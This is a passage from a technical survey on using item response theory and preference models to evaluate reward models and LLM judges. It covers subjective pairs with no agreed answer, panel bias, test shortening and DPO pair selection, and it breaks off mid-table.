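The last change requires new pairs. For mathematics, researchers could compare a solution with a copy that contains one wrong step, and also with an independently written wrong solution. For condolence notes, they could compare a note with a copy in which one sentence is colder, and also with a note by another writer. If the way pairs are constructed is the main cause, pairs in both domains should separate models better when the answers differ in one respect than when they differ in many.

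New pairs could also cover questions of taste, which the audit largely lacks. To learn whether models differ reliably in tone or creative judgement, researchers would need keys from enough people to measure which response most people prefer and what share disagree.

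## Pairs with no agreed answer

Knowing what share of people prefer each answer doesn't settle how to mark the minority. On the pair about caring for an elderly parent, if the key lists duty as the correct answer, every vote for freedom is marked as a mistake. This confuses preferences with comparisons, which Andrich (2002) separates in *Comparisons vs. Preferences*. People who taste two cups of coffee can say which is sweeter, and that comparison shouldn't depend on how much sugar they like. If they state a preference, they will pick the cup closer to their ideal amount of sugar.

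An answer key makes sense for a comparison, but for a preference it treats one person's ideal as correct.

Reward models usually make a similar assumption. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that standard methods fit a single reward function to a whole population, and that this can fail even when the same kind of function would fit every individual. Suppose half the population scores answers A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half is indifferent. A then beats B 69% of the time, as B does C. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to those two results predicts that A beats C 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%.

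### Choices that reveal the chooser

Psychologists have long used choices to measure the people who make them. A questionnaire might ask which of two jobs someone would rather do, with no right answer. In *Item response modeling of paired comparison and ranking data*, Maydeu-Olivares and Brown (2010) give each option i a utility

t_i = μ_i + λ_i η + ε_i,

where η is a trait of the person, μ_i is the option's average appeal, λ_i is how strongly its appeal depends on the trait, and ε_i is variation specific to that person and option. The person picks the option with the higher utility, so

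P(i over k) = Φ((−γ + (λ_i − λ_k)η) / √(ψ_i² + ψ_k² + ω²)).

Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The threshold γ sets which option an average person favours. The ψ² terms are the variances of the two ε's, and ω² allows for inconsistent choices. The model measures respondents, using a slope that belongs to each pair.

That slope depends on the difference between λ_i and λ_k, so two options that both appeal strongly to conformists make a poor pair. Its sign doesn't matter, since swapping the options reverses it. In Land and Bikel's audit, by contrast, a falling curve was a reason to suspect the key.

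Maydeu-Olivares and Brown applied the model to 1,069 Spanish adolescents who had chosen between six kinds of work in all 15 possible pairs. They interpreted η as conformity and found only one steep slope, −1.22, for artistic against conventional work. The other pairs revealed little about conformity, and the estimated reliability of the scores was between 0.43 and 0.62, which they call unacceptable. The questionnaire had a different purpose, so the result mainly shows that pairs need to contrast on the trait of interest.

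Each option has a single loading λ that is shared across its pairs, so the 66 pairs formed by twelve options need only 12 loadings. In simulations, 200 respondents were enough to estimate the curves accurately. Most preference datasets can't benefit from sharing loadings because each answer appears in only one or a few pairs.

### People who prefer what is nearest

In the model above, an option's appeal keeps rising or falling as the trait increases. Unfolding models instead give each person an ideal point on the same line as the answers, and an answer loses appeal as its distance from that point grows. Andrich (1989), in *A probabilistic IRT model for unfolding preference data*, based such a model for pairs on squared distance. A logistic version, with the person at θ and the answers at x_A and x_B, is

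P(A over B) = σ((θ − x_B)² − (θ − x_A)²) = σ(2(x_A − x_B)(θ − (x_A + x_B)/2)).

The θ² terms cancel, leaving the two-parameter curve. Its difficulty is the midpoint between the answers, and its discrimination is twice the distance between them. A steep curve therefore means that the answers express very different values, not that one is better. If every pair in a test has duty as the keyed answer, the fit will look normal, but "ability" will measure commitment to duty. Reversing all the keys would give the judge with the highest ability score the lowest one.

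A rising curve does not work when the keyed answer lies in the middle. Suppose a third answer about the elderly parent proposes a compromise. Freedom is at −1, the compromise at 0 and duty at 1. Ana, Ben and Chloe have their ideal points at −1, 0 and 1 respectively. A developer keys the compromise as the better answer in two pairs, once against duty and once against freedom.

| Person | Picks compromise over duty | Picks compromise over freedom | Expected marks out of 2 |
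|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (θ = −1) | 95% | 27% | 1.22 |
| Ben (θ = 0) | 73% | 73% | 1.46 |
| Chloe (θ = 1) | 27% | 95% | 1.22 |

No ranking of these people by ability makes both curves rise. Ana matches the key more often than Chloe when the alternative is duty but less often when it is freedom, so the first curve needs Ana ranked higher and the second needs Chloe ranked higher. Their total marks are equal, although they disagree strongly about the subject.

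Letting one of the slopes be negative solves the problem for pairs, because on the line from freedom to duty one curve falls and the other rises. It doesn't help when all three answers appear together, because the curve for the compromise rises and then falls. If each answer's chance of being chosen is proportional to e raised to minus its squared distance from the person, Ben picks the compromise 58% of the time and the other two each pick it 27% of the time. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (2026) notes that items with such curves give a lot of information about how far people are from the centre but little about which side they are on.

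*PAL* (2024) applies the ideal-point model to reward models. A learned function places answers in a space with many dimensions, and each answer's reward depends on its squared distance from an ideal point. Different people or groups can have different ideal points in the same space.

Locating those points requires several choices from each person, but many datasets do not record who made each choice. A developer who wants one chatbot for everyone must also decide how to combine the different rewards. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) states that, under certain conditions, the best single policy maximises the average reward across types of user. This is a utilitarian choice, and it may require knowing each annotator's type.

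### A panel's preference without a key

When developers have no human verdicts, they often use a panel of judges and take the majority vote. The model in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, from October 2026, estimates what the panel prefers on each pair. It describes the log-odds that judge j gives to answer A of pair i under judging condition c:

logit(p_ijc) = a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + ε_ijc.

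Each pair i has a number q_i, whose sign shows which answer the panel favours and whose size shows how strongly. Each judge j has a discrimination a_j and a leaning towards A, b_j. A change of condition, such as swapping the order of the answers, shifts the whole panel by δ_c and judge j by a further κ_jc, and ε is leftover noise. The model measures both pairs and judges without a term for a true answer.

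The researchers combine three warning signs into a risk score for each verdict: a nearly even predicted preference, a mismatch between a judge's confidence and the prediction from the other judges, and sensitivity to the judging conditions. Across five benchmarks, the panels' majority votes were wrong 27% of the time on average. In the lowest-risk half of the verdicts, the error rate was 14.7%, compared with 17.4% for the best alternative score.

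Measuring those errors still required an answer key, which was the known answer for MMLU and a human preference for Chatbot Arena. The panel disagreed with the key on 34% of the Arena pairs and about 20% of those with the lowest risk, compared with 23% and 6% on MMLU. Some of the Arena disagreements may just reflect differences in taste between the voters and the panel.

### Judges with different discriminations

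Xu and colleagues also work without an answer key. They model the probability that judge k prefers chatbot i to chatbot j as σ(γ_k(s_i − s_j)), where s_i is the chatbot's score and γ_k is the judge's discrimination. The model has no parameter for the pair or its prompt, so a comparison on an ethics question counts the same as one on an arithmetic question.

In one panel of eight judges, γ ranged from 0.046 to 3.511. The information in a verdict on two equally good chatbots is proportional to γ², so the sharpest judge's verdict carried nearly 6,000 times as much information as the weakest judge's. In simulations that weighted judges equally, the confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong scores as data accumulated.

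On 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, the weighted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 for the unweighted one. Xu and colleagues also note that weighting moved GPT-4 from third to first. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude-v1 scored 0.725, with intervals about 0.43 wide, so the data don't establish which was better. A human leaderboard also pools preferences, so matching it shows only that the judges' average resembles the voters' average, not that the judges agree with any particular group.

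A judge's discrimination can also depend on its instructions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fit a separate discrimination to each version of a judging prompt, including versions with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. Their model measures the judge and holds the quality of each rated answer constant across versions.

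### Hard for people and hard for judges

Judges may match people's average opinions and still struggle with different cases. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested this on 1,600 news summaries, which eight people and 17 language models had rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities. These are ratings of single texts, not choices between two. The researchers fitted an extended Rasch model to each group separately:

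log(P(score = c + 1) / P(score = c)) = θ_i − ρ_r − δ_d − τ_c.

Here θ_i is the quality of the summary, ρ_r is the rater's severity, δ_d is how hard it is to score well on that quality, and τ_c is the threshold between neighbouring scores. The researchers then measured how far each summary's actual ratings were from the model's predictions, and called the average gap residual hardness. It depends on which group rated the item, so the same summary has one value for people and another for judges.

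The two groups' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37, but their hardness values had a rank correlation of only 0.09. With just the three expert raters and the larger judges, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for hardness. Hardness values based on so few human ratings are noisy, which lowers their correlation with anything, but noise alone wouldn't explain why the mismatch depended on the quality being rated.

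Consistency, or whether a summary agrees with its source, is the most checkable of the four qualities. Judges found it hard in 75% of cases and people in 51%, where "hard" means above the group's own median difficulty. For coherence, which is more a matter of taste, the figures were 35% for judges and 57% for people. Developers who use judges to find the pairs that people disagree about could therefore pick the wrong ones.

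### A key that depends on the prompt

Some disagreements disappear once the user says what they want. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses this to build a test of reward models with 1,097 sets of answers. For each original prompt, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then read all four and wrote a new prompt for each answer, intended to make that answer the only suitable one. For example, in a set of answers that define armed robbery, a short, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one goes with a request for a talk to teenagers.

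The correct answer in each pair is therefore the one that matches the prompt, and when the prompt changes, the other answer becomes correct. Two language models reviewed the sets, a third settled their disagreements, and the researchers checked a 20% sample by hand.

A reward model that ranked the answers the same way for every prompt would get exactly 50% on these pairs, because the answer it prefers is right for one prompt and wrong for the other. The best of 24 reward models got 69.97%. Picking the right answer from all four was harder. The best score was 49.27%, compared with 25% for a fixed ranking.

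The Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest pairwise accuracy. The Llama version got 67.99%, although it is about ten points ahead on RM-Bench. A lead on a benchmark with one fixed standard evidently doesn't guarantee a lead when the standard varies.

Both Skywork models scored lowest on reasoning, at 65.9% and 63.8%. Zhou and Li had checked that both answers in each mathematics and code pair were correct, so a reward model couldn't succeed by finding a mistake.

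RMGAP tests whether a reward model can follow a preference that the prompt makes clear. Developers could write similar prompts for moral questions, such as one from a user who says that duty to parents comes first. They could then mark the answer that fits that user's values as correct without endorsing those values. These prompts wouldn't help with users who don't mention their values.

### Several orderings in one model

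The models of judges above assume that each judge applies one standard, apart from noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young tested that assumption on seven language models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). They repeatedly asked each model which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers varied the wording and order of the questions.

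If a model has a single preference ordering and its choices vary only through independent noise, those choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that when A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A's win rate over C should be at least as high as the larger of those two win rates. One study rejected this condition for nearly every combination of model and task, and the violations remained after controlling for wording and order.

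They then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

P(i beats j) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k)σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)].

With probability π_k, the language model answers according to ordering k, in which item i has score θ_ik. Within that ordering, it chooses at random with probability α_k. The orderings describe how the language model chooses as a judge, and individual pairs have no discrimination parameter.

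In most cases, the mixture predicted pairs left out of the fit at least as well as a single ordering did. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives. They were small or absent for jokes and city sizes, even though the fit found several orderings in most of the models.

A model can produce several orderings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by size among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. City size has a correct answer, so these differences reflect confusion about a fact.

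Another explanation is a single standard that shifts. *The wandering ideal point model*, by De Soete, Carroll and DeSarbo, describes an unfolding model in which, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A need only beat C as often as the smaller of those two win rates. This could explain some of the violations, but not a true cycle like the one in GPT-OSS 20B's choices. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

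The researchers fitted the same mixture to human answers to the car dilemmas. The largest ordering, with 59% of the weight, prioritizes children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, ranks doctors and executives above them, and the remaining 15% follows neither pattern clearly. These are shares of comparisons, not of people, so one person may have used more than one ordering. An answer key based on the largest ordering would still count many coherent choices as errors.

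### Shared preference and shared bias

If a panel's consensus replaces the key, the whole panel may be biased. Suppose every judge likes a confident tone, which adds u_i to the appeal of answer A in pair i. The log-odds become a_j(q_i + u_i) + b_j, so we can estimate only the sum of q_i and u_i from the responses. More judges with the same bias would make that estimate more precise but would not separate q_i from u_i. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* calls this correlation collapse, and Xu and colleagues leave shared biases to future work.

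One approach is to change the judging conditions and check whether the verdict holds. On one Arena pair, every judge chose the answer that the human had rejected, but the risk score was 0.967 out of 1 because the verdict depended heavily on the order of the answers. Vote counts can't distinguish between pairs that received identical votes from the same judges, but among such pairs the risk score was higher for a wrong verdict than for a right one 69% of the time.

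This works less well when the bias is towards a feature of the answers themselves, such as a confident tone, because swapping the answers doesn't change that feature. On LLMBar, a test of instruction-following, the score was barely better than chance at finding errors among the panel's confident verdicts. Exposing a bias towards tone or length requires rewriting the answers, as Yang and colleagues did when they reversed the length difference between legal documents.

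Xu and colleagues recommend panels drawn from several model families, which helps only if the families have different biases. Adding pairs with undisputed answers would expose judges that pick a confident tone over a correct answer, but it wouldn't show whose values a panel should follow on pairs with no agreed answer.

A defender of consensus could reply that a value-laden pair has no true answer, so the panel can't get it wrong. On that view, q_i accurately describes what this panel prefers, and the error is to present it as what people prefer. The two can differ greatly. Google's Gemma 4 31B had only one ordering on the car dilemmas, which resembled the ordering held by the largest group of people. A panel of such models would agree strongly on dilemmas that divide people, and q_i would be large on those pairs.

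## Choosing pairs for a shorter test

Running models on thousands of pairs and paying people to judge the answers is expensive, so developers who shorten a test try to keep the pairs that reveal the most about a model's ability. This can easily remove pairs that people disagree on, because disagreement between raters is one of the things that flattens a pair's curve, and a pair with a flat curve reveals little about ability.

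Suppose a developer has 500 checkable pairs and 500 subjective ones but can use only 100. All the pairs have the same difficulty b, and the models have abilities close to b, so the information from a pair is proportional to the square of its slope, a². Within each kind of pair, the slopes follow a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale. The median slope of the checkable pairs is 1.56 times that of the subjective ones, the ratio of 11.1 to 7.1 from Land and Bikel's audit. The example is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how slopes vary within two such pools, and few of the audit's uncheckable pairs were about taste.

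The 100 most informative pairs are the 100 with the highest slopes, so the developer needs the cut-off that leaves 100 pairs above it. The natural logarithm of 1.56 is 0.445, or 1.11 standard deviations. A cut-off that is z standard deviations above the checkable median is therefore z + 1.11 above the subjective median. If Q(z) is the share of a normal distribution above z, then

500Q(z) + 500Q(z + 1.11) = 100.

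The solution is z = 0.92. About 17.9% of the checkable pairs and 2.1% of the subjective pairs are above the cut-off, so the short test has 89 checkable pairs and 11 subjective ones. The table shows how the mix changes with the assumptions.

| Ratio of median slopes | Standard deviation of log slope | Pairs kept | Checkable | Subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.4 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.31 | 0.4 | 100 | 77 | 23 |
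| 1.56 | 0.4 | 100 | 89 | 11 |
| 2.00 | 0.4 | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| 1.56 | 0.8 | 100 | 73 | 27 |
| 1.56 | 0.4 | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| 1.56 | 0.4 | 500 | 355 | 145 |

The ratio of 1.31 comes from the more cautious comparison in the audit, 9.7 to 7.4. The mix is more even when the slopes vary more, because more subjective pairs are then steep enough to qualify, and less even when the test is shorter. The standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.8 roughly match the range across safety benchmarks in Spagliardi and colleagues' study, where the lowest is slightly above 0.4.

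The 100 pairs the developer selects this way give 3.5 times as much information as 100 random pairs from the same pool.

### Steep questions and informative questions

Real pools also vary in difficulty, which can change the result completely. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted the four-parameter curve to 12 language models' answers to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. Their method, PSN-IRT, uses two neural networks. One takes the identity of a language model and outputs its ability θ, and the other takes the identity of a question and outputs a, b, c and d. Training adjusts both networks until the curve predicts the recorded answers.

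They then selected questions by discrimination or by information and checked how closely the resulting model ranking matched one based on two public arenas, where people vote on answers. They measured the match with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

| Questions used | τ with weak models included | τ for strong models only |
|---|---|---|
| All 41,871 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
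| 1,000 at random | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 with the highest discrimination | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 with the most information | 0.69 | 0.90 |

The values in the last column imply seven strong models, which form 21 pairs. The order from the most informative questions matched the human votes for 20 of those pairs, compared with 13 for the full set of questions.

The most discriminating questions did much worse because the strong models got almost identical scores on them. Few questions had a difficulty above 1, but the best models had abilities above 3. For a model at θ = 3, a question with a = 2.5 and b = 0 is so easy that a right answer reveals almost nothing. Assuming no guessing, a question with a = 0.8 and the same difficulty gives 14 times as much information.

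The benchmarks' averages show the same reversal. MATH had the highest mean discrimination, 1.58, and GPQA Diamond the lowest, 0.86, yet the average GPQA question gave 3.5 times as much information as the average MATH question. Selecting questions by discrimination would therefore favour mathematics, even though the hard science questions are more informative. A domain with low discrimination can still be useful in a short test if the difficulty of its questions matches the models' ability.

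Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of the chosen questions came from each benchmark. All 11 benchmarks have reference answers, so we can't use their pool to test whether selection drops questions of taste. However, one of their examples looks like a question of taste. It asks what a girl talking in her yard does next, and several of its options are plausible. Its discrimination is 0.004, compared with 2.62 for a problem about exchange rates and the price of gelato.

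Twelve models are also very few for this purpose, because they can produce only 4,096 different patterns of right and wrong answers. Thousands of the 41,871 questions must therefore share a pattern with another question. The responses can't show which of two such questions is steeper, so any difference between their fitted slopes comes from the fitting procedure.

### Pairs on which reward models disagree

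Another approach looks for disagreement between reward models instead of using the curves. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this approach to compare ten reward models. They drew 1,000 prompts from six benchmarks, including mathematics, code and the everyday requests of AlpacaEval, and had a language model make them more complex. Five language models answered each prompt, and every reward model scored every answer. They then rescaled each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1.

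For two reward models A and B, they looked for pairs of answers with the largest value of

|(s_A1 − s_A2) − (s_B1 − s_B2)|,

where s_A1 is A's score for the first answer. The value is largest when A strongly prefers one answer and B strongly prefers the other. They took the top ten pairs for each of the 45 combinations of reward models, which gave 450 pairs instead of the 10,000 they would have needed to judge every pair of answers. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better answer in each, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the results into a ranking.

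Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of its pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B, which agreed unusually often with the bad keys in Land and Bikel's audit, came last with 24.9%, although it does well on RewardBench 2. These percentages cover only pairs on which two reward models disagreed. One of the two must be right on each pair, so the average should be about 50%, and across the ten models it was 49.9%. The Llama model's 24.9% therefore doesn't mean that it is wrong about three quarters of all pairs.

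Some of those disputes may have been about style. In one pair, both answers to a question about a lemming jumping off a cliff explain that mass suicide is a myth. Claude preferred the more comprehensive answer, and a Skywork model preferred the shorter one. Such a pair could easily have a flat curve in a large panel, but selection by disagreement keeps it. This method may therefore favour subjective pairs more than selection by slope does.

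Luo and colleagues do not break down the 450 pairs by domain. In a separate check of 200 pairs, the majority of three human researchers agreed with Claude on 94.5%. That is high for questions of taste, so most of the pairs probably had a fairly clear winner, at least for these three people.

The rescaling may also affect the ranking. A single extreme score squeezes the rest of a reward model's scores together, so its scores for two answers are rarely far apart. Its disagreements with another model will then mostly be on pairs where the other model is very confident, and those pairs are likely to favour the other model.

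### Weighting questions to match preferences

A short test can reproduce a full benchmark's results perfectly and still rank models differently from the people who use them. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues tried to correct the ranking by giving each question its own weight (*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, 2026). They used the results of 4,364 language models on 21,065 questions from five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. A model's score was the weighted sum of its right answers, s = Σ w_m x_m, where w_m is the weight of question m and x_m is 1 if the model got it right and 0 otherwise.

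The target was a ranking of models by preference. The study had no human votes on thousands of models, so it used reward models to score the language models' replies to another benchmark, IFEval. It then chose weights that minimised log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))) over all pairs in which model i ranked above model j. This is the usual reward-model loss, applied to whole language models instead of individual answers.

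The weights were learned from models with up to 30 billion parameters and tested on larger ones. The table shows rank correlations with the target for two of the reward models, both trained to score helpfulness.

| Test | ArmoRM | GPT-2 reward model |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, equal weights | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| metabench | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Best single task | 0.50 | 0.27 |
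| Learned weights | 0.71 | 0.39 |

To shorten a benchmark, metabench drops questions that barely separate models and searches for a subset that predicts the full score, while tinyBenchmarks groups questions with similar response patterns and keeps one from each group. Both matched the target about as well as the full benchmark did, as expected of methods designed to reproduce its score. If a benchmark gives too little weight to something people care about, an accurate short version will too.

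The two approaches also work together. When Gutierrez and colleagues shortened the test to 1,500 questions with metabench and then learned weights for those questions, the rank correlation for models above 13 billion parameters was 0.68, compared with 0.67 when they learned weights for all the questions.

Some of the learned weights are negative, so a right answer to those questions lowers a model's score. Gutierrez and colleagues found that banning negative weights made the ranking worse. The weighted test predicts preferences, but its score can no longer be read as the share of right answers. The test also inherits any bias in the reward models that supplied the target.

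The questions with the largest weights were examined in only one experiment, where the target was skill at physics. Instruction-following questions made up the largest share of the top tenth, well ahead of geometry. A request for a rap without the words "Yo", "check" and "peace" had one of the highest weights. A question's subject is evidently a poor guide to what it predicts. But this experiment doesn't show which domains would gain weight if the target were human preference.

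### How Arena-Hard filtered its prompts

Developers can also select prompts before any model has answered them. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes how the developers of Arena-Hard grouped 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena by topic. GPT-4 Turbo scored each prompt for qualities such as complexity, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The developers dropped prompts that scored below 6 and topics with a mean score below 5, and kept 500 prompts.

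The technical accuracy criterion comes close to requiring that the answer be checkable. A request for a condolence note could get credit for creativity and real-world use but probably not for technical accuracy, so a high cut-off would tend to exclude it.

The filter worked. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, reported that Arena-Hard separated models much better than MT-Bench and agreed with the arena's English-language ranking 89.1% of the time. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* proposes the same two standards, separation and agreement with human preference, for benchmarks in general. But a test can agree with an overall ranking even if it leaves out a domain, if models that are good at hard technical prompts are usually popular too.

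The second version has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*. Creative writing makes up a third of the test. The addition suggests that the filter for hard prompts had left too little creative writing, but the developers may have had other reasons.

No study has directly measured whether selection underweights subjective questions. Researchers would need to start with a pool of both subjective and objective questions and report the share of each before and after selection. Luo and colleagues' pool comes closest, since it mixes mathematics and code with everyday requests. Labelling their 450 pairs and comparing them with a random sample would be an easy first test.

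### Adaptive tests that return to a few kinds of item

An adaptive test can select one kind of item more and more often as it goes on. Lee and Li (2026) studied this mathematically in *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing*, which covers tests that measure several traits. Their work doesn't involve language models.

Suppose a test measures a main trait and a second trait that also affects the answers. Their rule picks the item that minimises

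Var(main trait) + δ × Var(second trait),

where the variances describe the expected error of the two estimates after the next answer. With δ = 1 both traits matter equally. With δ close to zero, the second matters very little.

Lee and Li prove that under this rule the share of each type of item settles at a fixed value as the test gets longer, provided that the best mix is unique. This happens because the same types keep giving the most information once the estimates of the two traits have nearly stopped moving. Lee and Li also simulated a pool with 30 types of item and 100 copies of each. In the run they describe in detail, with 100 items and δ = 1, the test used only five of the 30 types, and most of the proportions were close to their final values after 30 items.

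When all 200 items had different slopes and difficulties, the test concentrated on items with similar values. Real pools of preference pairs are more like this varied set. If subjective pairs have flatter slopes, an adaptive test could pass over most of them without anyone deciding to exclude them.

The weight δ helps keep the second trait in the test, because the error in that trait's estimate falls only if the test keeps including pairs that measure it. But δ helps only with traits that are in the model. If a developer fits one ability to all the pairs, the formula has no separate variance for taste, so the rule doesn't choose pairs to measure it.

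### Whether steep pairs predict useful reward models

Dropping subjective pairs would matter less if the remaining pairs still predicted how useful a reward model is. The most direct way to test this is to train a language model with each reward model and compare the results, but that takes a lot of compute.

*A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations to predict those results more cheaply. One part of the benchmark has 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena with human verdicts, and the other has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 sampled responses to each. To learn which measurements were useful, the researchers also trained language models with different reward models and collected human votes on the results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* describes the benchmark as the first for reward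 models with an explicit link to human preferences after training.

Malik and colleagues made a similar comparison for RewardBench 2. They had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and let each of 113 reward models pick the best. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

Factuality had the highest correlation with how well a reward model picks answers, while focus had one of the lower ones. In Land and Bikel's audit, however, factuality had the lowest discrimination of the five domains they covered, and focus had the highest. A developer who shortened the benchmark by keeping its most discriminating items would therefore drop factuality first.

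The comparison is limited because the audit's slopes come mostly from general language models, on a scale dominated by mathematics, while the correlations come from reward models. Also, six of the seven benchmarks used to measure the picks have checkable answers, so a reward model with excellent judgement about tone would get little credit for it in this experiment. Malik and colleagues similarly consider focus valuable even though none of the seven benchmarks tests it directly.

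Results after training were much harder to predict. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train a language model with proximal policy optimisation. Reward models with very low scores on RewardBench 2 gave worse results, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. The exceptions were reward models built from a different base model than the one in training, or trained on different prompts. Some of these gave poor results despite top benchmark scores. No choice of pairs could have revealed this problem, because it depends on the model the developer wants to train.

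*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution. Accuracy on preference pairs treats every departure from the true reward as harmful, but errors differ in how they affect training. A pair can therefore sharply separate reward models that make a particular error from those that don't, even if that error has little effect on the model being trained.

### Quotas, separate scales and minimum coverage

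The simplest remedy is to fix the number of pairs from each domain and select the most informative pairs within each domain. In the example with 1,000 pairs, a developer could take the 50 steepest pairs of each kind. This gives 11% less information than the 89–11 split and raises the standard error of θ by 6%. Matching the 89–11 split would take about 20 extra pairs, for a total of 60 of each kind.

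RewardBench 2 balances its six domains by counting each for a sixth of the final score, although they range from 102 to 495 prompts. Each of the 160 precise-instruction prompts therefore has about three times the weight of a focus prompt. This weighting also adds more noise from the small domains. The standard error is 3.9 percentage points for a reward model that gets 40% of the precise-instruction prompts right, and 1.3 points for one that gets 90% of the focus prompts right.

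A quota controls how many subjective pairs are in the test but not what they measure. If θ mostly reflects mathematical skill, the steepest subjective pairs will be those that models good at mathematics also get right. The quota could then be filled with pairs of condolence notes where one note has the wrong name, rather than pairs that differ in tone.

Estimating a separate ability for each domain avoids this, because the developer can then choose subjective pairs by how well their results correlate with those of other subjective pairs. Chatbot Arena similarly separates its leaderboards, and *Chatbot Arena Categories* (Li, Chiang and colleagues) lists rankings for mathematics, coding, instruction-following and other uses, and adds one for creative writing.

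Separate scales need more data. If the developer in the example splits 100 pairs evenly between them and the slopes stay the same, the standard error is 26% higher than on the single scale for checkable ability and almost twice as high for subjective ability. Subjective pairs might have steeper slopes on their own scale, which would lower the standard error for subjective ability. Choosing a single winner also requires deciding how much each ability counts.

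Minimum coverage is a looser rule that requires a few items from every topic. The Arena-Hard paper describes a second test that follows such a rule, with two prompts from each of 125 topics in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. These were the topics with the highest quality scores, so the rule ensured coverage only of topics that had already passed a quality filter.

A test needs many prompts to cover many topics. Covering each of AIR-Bench's risk categories once would take 314 prompts, and one prompt per category would still miss most problems. If a model gives unsafe answers to 30% of the prompts in a category, a developer needs seven prompts to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer. Seven prompts for every category comes to 2,198, or nearly 40% of the full benchmark.

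## Choosing pairs for training

The pairs that best reveal a model's quality in a short test are not necessarily the ones that improve it in training. A pair that every strong model gets right and every weak model gets wrong is excellent for testing, but strong models have nothing left to learn from it and weak models may be unable to learn it.

The usual reward-model loss shows how the two purposes differ. If a reward model gives the keyed answer a probability of p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the two scores has magnitude 1 − p. This is 0.05 when p = 0.95, 0.5 when the model is undecided, and 0.95 when p = 0.05, so training puts the most weight on pairs that the model confidently gets wrong. Item information, by contrast, is close to zero when a wrong response is almost certain.

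A mislabelled pair also does more damage in training than in a test, where it takes one mark off a good model's score. Training on the pair pushes the model towards the worse answer, and the push is strongest when the model is most confident in the better one.

Estimating a pair's discrimination requires responses from many models, but a developer usually wants to train just one. Training schemes therefore tend to use simpler measures, such as how difficult a pair is for one model or how often that model's repeated verdicts on the pair disagree.

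### Three definitions of a hard pair

Much of this research uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO gives each answer y to a prompt x an implicit reward,

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π is the model's probability of writing the answer, π_ref is the same probability before DPO, and β sets the scale. The implicit gap of a pair is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, and the loss is −log σ(gap).

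Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, favour hard pairs. They used a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO to compute the implicit reward gap for every pair, kept the 10% with the smallest gaps, and trained other models on them. They argue that among pairs with a gap of zero or more, those closest to zero give the largest gradients. But their rule ranks gaps by signed value, so it first selects the pairs with the most negative gaps, where the Llama model gives the rejected answer a higher implicit reward. Such a pair may be hard, mislabelled or a matter of taste, and the gap doesn't show which.

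They tested the method on one dataset of human preferences and three synthetic datasets. The table shows the accuracy of reward models trained on one of the synthetic datasets, Skywork's 77,000 pairs.

| RewardBench subset | Smallest gaps (10% of pairs) | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Hard chat | 77.9% | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 84.5% | 77.8% | 80.1% |
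| Reasoning | 61.4% | 63.4% | 83.5% |

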